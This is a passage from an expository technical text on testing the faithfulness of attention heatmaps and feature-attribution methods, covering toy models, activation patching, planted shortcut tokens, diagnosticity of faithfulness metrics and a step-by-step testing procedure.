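Total effects include everything passed on through other genes, like the change in C in the earlier chain. CRISPR experiments measure only something like total effects, so Kendiukhov could not separate direct from total effects in this way.

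The relevance scores for the altered gene's own activity identified its direct targets with modest accuracy, but better than chance. As a control, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues randomly rewired the network 999 times, keeping each gene's number of incoming and outgoing links. None of the rewired networks matched the scores as well as the true network did (p = 0.001). But the scores didn't distinguish links that raised a target's activity from links that lowered it, and they didn't match the total effects. The model's poor predictions may partly explain these failures, since a faithful attribution can't recover regulation that the model didn't learn. Its average error (0.855) was larger than the error from predicting the mean of the altered cells (0.606).

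The team also simulated a biologist who knows only which of the six most strongly changed genes are direct targets. All the scores easily beat randomly chosen targets, but none did significantly better against the true network than against the rewired ones. Much like variance in K562 cells, the scores picked out genes that respond strongly but did not distinguish direct targets from the rest.

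## When the tests agree and when they disagree

Two tests of the same heatmap can contradict each other even when both are carried out correctly. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four attribution methods to score the words of "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". On the sufficiency test, leave-one-out ranked best and LIME worst. When they removed words in order of importance until the model's decision flipped, LIME ranked best and leave-one-out worst.

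Sufficiency measures how well the model does with only the top words, while counting removals measures how well it does without them. The relation between the two results depends on how the words combine to affect the model's output.

### Two toy models

Suppose an output y depends on only two words, A and B. Let x_A be 1 if the text contains A and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for x_B. In the either-word model, one of the words is enough, like "awful" and "dreadful" in a negative review:

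y = x_A + x_B − x_A x_B

In the both-words model, neither is enough alone, like "not" and "bad" in "not bad":

y = x_A x_B

With both words present, y is 1 in both models. The even heatmap gives each word a weight of 0.5. The one-word heatmap gives A almost all the weight and B the rest.

In the either-word model, removing A leaves y = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the output doesn't change and A's leave-one-out score is 0. The gradient for A is 1 − x_B, which is also 0. The same holds for B, so both methods score the only two relevant words as irrelevant. In the both-words model, removing either word gives y = 0, and the gradient for A is x_B, so both methods give each word a score of 1. In a ten-word text, the leave-one-out scores for this second model have a Pearson correlation of 1 with the even heatmap and 0.67 with the one-word heatmap.

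Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that if two features, A and B, are interchangeable, a test that removes features in turn will make whichever is removed first look useless. They add that retraining can also mislead. If the original model used only A, a new model trained without A may reach the same accuracy with B, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that A hadn't mattered.

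Tests that change weights require an actual attention layer. Suppose the either-word model has one, in which the states at A and B are 1, all other states are 0, and the output is 1 if the weighted average exceeds 0.5. Any division of the weight between A and B gives an average of 1, so even the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose divergence is the maximum of 0.69, produce the same output.

In the both-words model, let A's state be (1, 0) and B's be (0, 1), and let the model output 1 if both entries of their weighted average are at least 0.25. The even heatmap gives (0.5, 0.5), so the output is 1. The output stays 1 only if A's share of the weight is between 0.25 and 0.75, so alternative weights that preserve it have a divergence of at most 0.034 from the even ones. The one-word heatmap would give (1, 0) and therefore the wrong output.

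The both-words model can produce the one-word heatmap only if its encoder mixes the words. Suppose every state becomes (1, 1) when both words are present. All the weight can then go to A, and setting that weight to zero doesn't change the output, because B's state contains the same information. But deleting the word A changes B's state to (0, 1) and the output to 0.

The table gives the fall in the output for each test. The last column uses the mixed states.

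| Test | Either word, even heatmap | Either word, one-word heatmap | Both words, even heatmap | Both words, one-word heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness: delete the highlighted words | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency: keep only the highlighted words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero the weight on A and rescale | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Move all the weight to B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
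| Ablate the only head | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The even heatmap does well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency in both models. The one-word heatmap passes only sufficiency in the either-word model and only comprehensiveness in the both-words model. Ablating the head shows that the output depends on attention, but it gives the same result in every column, so it can't distinguish a good heatmap from a bad one.

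### The same logic inside a network

Parts of a network can also be interchangeable or jointly necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares two ways of copying activations between runs of a model. Noising inserts activations from an altered text into a run on the original text to find which ones break the output. Denoising inserts activations from the original text into a run on the altered text to find which ones restore it.

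If a component needs input from two others, noising any one of the three breaks the output, but denoising only one of the two inputs does nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either input is enough, denoising detects all three components, but noising either input alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads as an imperfect example of this second case. They cite the Hydra effect study's estimate that backups replace about 70% of a lost contribution, which leaves about 30% for a noising test to detect.

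When an output needs two parts of a model, an automatic search may miss one of them. In an example from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), the output needs both A and B, and the search restores A first. This changes nothing, so the search discards A as irrelevant but leaves it restored. Restoring B then brings back the output, and the search returns only B. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore combines noising and denoising.

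The tests should agree when the components' contributions add up, because deleting a component and keeping only that component both detect its contribution. If y = 0.5 x_A + 0.5 x_B, where each x is 1 when its word is present and 0 when it is deleted, y falls from 1 to 0.5 whether we delete one word or keep only that word.

Restoring one component can recover the output even if that component isn't the whole explanation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to recover the prediction, because the activation comes from the original run, where the neuron had received the head's output. Noising the head shows that the model needs it too.

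### What pushes the tests apart in real models

Deleting a word removes nearly the same information as zeroing its attention weight only if the encoder doesn't mix information between words, as in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. Mixing may also affect deletion tests. Chan and colleagues suggest that removing important words from BERT's input has an especially large effect on the output because it changes the states of all the other words.

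Interventions on tokens, weights and heads also leave different paths for information to flow through the model. This is why Laya's accuracy didn't fall when Khan and his co-authors cut only the links from the text to the option markers. Attention sinks make raw weights disagree with scores based on content, but an ablation may show that the model depends on the sink, as Cunningham and Cirone found in LLaMA.

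If a task doesn't require attention, a model retrained with uniform weights does about as well as one with learned weights. But a model that has already learned to use attention may lose accuracy when its weights are made uniform, as the newsgroup classifiers did. When the input is redundant or later components compensate for a removal, the model resembles the either-word model, so removing several words or components together can reveal effects that don't appear when they are removed one at a time, as happened with the name-writing heads in GPT-2 small.

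Substitute weights are harder to find when a model has more output classes, because the weights have fewer free directions. The earlier count for two classes extends to K classes. With a linear last layer, the probabilities fix K − 1 differences between raw scores. The weights must also sum to 1, so at least T − K free directions remain for T tokens. A 179-word review has at least 177 free directions with two classes and at least 169 with ten. But more classes tend to make decision flips easier, because the decision can change to more alternatives.

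Longer texts allow more ways to choose substitute weights and add pairs of unimportant words to a rank correlation. The ICE experiments suggest that text length can also change which replacement rule gives the higher score.

| Condition | Tests that it pushes apart | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder mixes tokens | Deleting a word and zeroing its weight | Only the deletion changes the output |
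| The task doesn't need attention | Retraining with uniform weights and imposing them on a trained model | Only the trained model gets worse |
| The input is redundant | Single and joint deletion; comprehensiveness and sufficiency | A word is enough but not necessary |
| The model has few outputs | Substituting weights and deleting words | Many different weights work, but the words still matter |
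| The text is long | Rank correlation and tests of the top words | Minor words dominate the correlation |
| The replacement rule changes | The same test with deletion and with infill | Either rule can give the higher score |
| Attention sinks are present | Raw attention and value-corrected scores | A large weight with little content |
| Later components compensate | Total and direct effects; single and joint ablation | A single ablation understates a head's role |
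| The interventions act in different places | Tests on tokens, weights and heads | Cutting one link leaves other routes open |

### Planting words that must matter

Researchers can find out which test or heatmap is right by building cases where they know the answer. Zhou and colleagues did this for attention, using 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned positive and negative labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Nothing else in the text predicted the label, so any accurate classifier had to use the articles.

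The BiLSTM with attention classified more than 97% of the reviews correctly. It gave the articles only 8.6% of its attention, about the same as their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, their average share of attention was 10.3%.

In two other versions, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. When these were in the first half, they received an average of 15.9% of the attention and made up 4.1% of the words, but the standard deviation across runs was 25.7 points. When they were in the second half, they averaged 12.0% of the attention. By subtraction, the irrelevant articles in the first half then received about 12.6%.

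Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention can hardly serve as attribution in this setting. Their experiment supports this well for heatmaps that colour words. It is weaker evidence about the weights themselves, because a BiLSTM can carry information about an article to the state at "beer" and correctly attend there. A review also contains many articles, and any one of them is enough to identify the label. Zeroing the weights on the articles would help distinguish a misleading heatmap from a model that ignores those positions.

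Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial tokens in three datasets, but did not test attention. Their shortcuts had three forms:

- a single token that determines the label
- a token that determines the label only if a second token is also present
- a pair of tokens whose order determines the label.

They made each dataset 20% larger by adding examples with planted tokens that served as a shortcut, then checked whether the models had learned to use it. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, these models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so the other words did not help predict the label. This is better evidence that a model uses the planted tokens than their presence in its training data.

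The next table shows precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, on short film reviews. Gradient length is the length of the gradient with respect to a token's input vector. Gradient × input multiplies that gradient by the input vector.

| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
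| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The two gradient methods ranked in opposite order on the LSTM and BERT. A method that succeeded with one token didn't always succeed with two. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered the precision for a single token from 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.43. An attention score may therefore fail such a test because of the way it combines heads and layers.

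Researchers can know even more about a network if they build it by hand. Bastings and colleagues cite Hao's 2020 work on hand-built LSTMs, but warn that results from such models may not hold for models trained on real data. The two toy models above have the same limitation, since they show what a test can miss but not how often it misses it in practice.

### Testing the measures of faithfulness

A planted word shows whether a heatmap is right. Chan and colleagues wanted to know whether common measures of faithfulness can recognise a better explanation. They defined diagnosticity as the probability that a measure F scores explanation u above explanation v, given that u is more faithful:

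D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

For u, they used scores from LIME, leave-one-out, gradients or Integrated Gradients, but not attention. For v, they used random scores. They compared 8,000 such pairs for each model and dataset.

For BERT, comprehensiveness rated the real explanation above random scores in 76.7% of pairs, and sufficiency did so in 73.6%. The measure based on the share of words removed before the decision flipped did so in 67.6%. The measure based on whether removing the single top word flipped the decision did so in only 8.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Removing one word rarely flips a decision, so most pairs tied, and a tie counted as a failure. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that this measure favoured random scores.

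The experiment assumes that real methods are more faithful than random scores. Basu and Chakraborty later found that gradient scores did worse than random scores in half of their deletion cases, so a measure could be penalized for correctly rating a bad explanation below random. Distinguishing a real method from random scores is also easier than choosing between two plausible heatmaps.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid both problems by editing what a model treats as true. They studied explanations written in ordinary language, not attention. For example, one version of a model might be edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version but not to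 the second, so a good measure should score it higher for the first.

They made most of these edits by putting the new facts in the prompt and wrote matching explanations for each version. They tested seven measures on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, across four tasks. The table gives diagnosticity for the measures that apply to a chain of thought, with Qwen first and Gemma second.

| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
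|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Insert mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| Compare influences on answer and explanation | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

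Zaman and Srivastava report that no measure scored statistically significantly above 0.5 in all eight cases. Paraphrasing scored above 0.5 in all eight, but the difference was significant in only five, and its best score was 0.609. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked well for Qwen on fact-checking but badly for Gemma, so a measure's success with one model is poor evidence that it will work with another.

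They also checked whether the edits had worked. After a successful edit, the explanation that matches the model's new facts should be more predictable to the model than the other one. This was nearly always true for fact-checking but less than half the time for analogies. The 0.939 for analogies is therefore hard to interpret, because the supposedly faithful explanation may not have been faithful.

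Graded scores did much better than yes-or-no scores. For Qwen on fact-checking, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots had a diagnosticity of 0.824 when it measured the change in the prediction score, and 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. Ties explain much of this gap, as in the study by Chan and colleagues, but a measure that produces mostly ties is of little use for comparing explanations.

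Researchers could use a similar design for attention by training two classifiers that give the same answer from different planted words, then checking whether a faithfulness test rates each model's own heatmap above the other's. This comparison would be harder than one against random scores and closer to the choice between two plausible heatmaps.

### A procedure for testing a heatmap

1. **State the claim.** Name the model, the output and the attention signal, and say whether the highlighted words are supposed to be necessary, sufficient or the only explanation.
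2. **Choose an intervention that matches it.** Delete the words to test whether they are necessary, and keep only those words to test whether they are sufficient. Substitute other weights to test whether the heatmap is the only one that works. To test whether the model uses a particular weight, zero it and keep the states fixed. To test a head, ablate it and also measure its direct effect.
3. **Verify that the intervention took effect.** Inspect the changed weights or activations, and make sure that a head ablation happens before the output projection. Then try the whole procedure on a model that must use a planted word, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.
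4. **Use a graded measure.** Record the change in probability or log-probability, not only whether the answer changes.
5. **Add random baselines and held-out data.** Compare the chosen tokens or heads with many random sets of equal size. Choose any heads, layers or thresholds on one part of the data and report results on another.
6. **Repeat the test with a second replacement rule.** Masking is a natural choice for a model that met masked text in training, such as the Guide Labs model of Madsen and colleagues. For other models, deletion and infill at least distort the text in different ways.

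The second rule can have a known correct result when a task's input has two parts. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replace one part with the same part of another example. In an inference task, a sentence about shuffling men might be paired with the unrelated premise "The dog barked", which makes "neutral" the right answer. A model that keeps its original non-neutral answer is probably ignoring the premise. They checked 50 replacements by hand in each of ten datasets, and the expected change of answer was correct in 92% to 100% of cases. The test concerns attentiveness to parts of the input and doesn't examine attention weights.

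The next table shows how to interpret the results of the two deletion tests. An effect counts as large if it is clearly larger than the effect of deleting random sets of words. The output counts as preserved if the highlighted words preserve it clearly better than random words do.

| Deleting the highlighted words | Keeping only those words | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
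| Large effect | Output preserved | The words are necessary and sufficient as a set | Test smaller sets |
| Little effect | Output preserved | Other words can take their place | Delete the next-ranked words too |
| Large effect | Output lost | The words are necessary but incomplete | Add words until the output returns |
| Little effect | Output lost | The heatmap misses the relevant words, or highlights too few | Test a larger share and another attention signal |

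If both replacement rules give the same result, the evidence is stronger, but the rules may still share a bias. Basu and Chakraborty examined four cases in which gradients highlighted the word "a" instead of a revealing adjective, and the win rate was 0% under both rules. They also cite cases of "genuinely faithful" explanations in which both rates exceeded 77%. This second set of cases is partly circular as a check, because the high win rates were the main evidence that those explanations were faithful. If the rules disagree, both results belong in the report, and the gap between them indicates how much the conclusion depends on the choice of rule.

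When tests on words and tests on weights disagree, the follow-up depends on which test changes the output. If deleting a word changes the output but zeroing its attention weight doesn't, the word's information may be taking another route, which cutting links in several layers may reveal. If zeroing the weight changes the output but deleting the word doesn't, the state at that position may carry information from other words, or the position may be an attention sink. Replacing the word while keeping its position can help tell these apart, because a sink should keep receiving attention whatever word is there.
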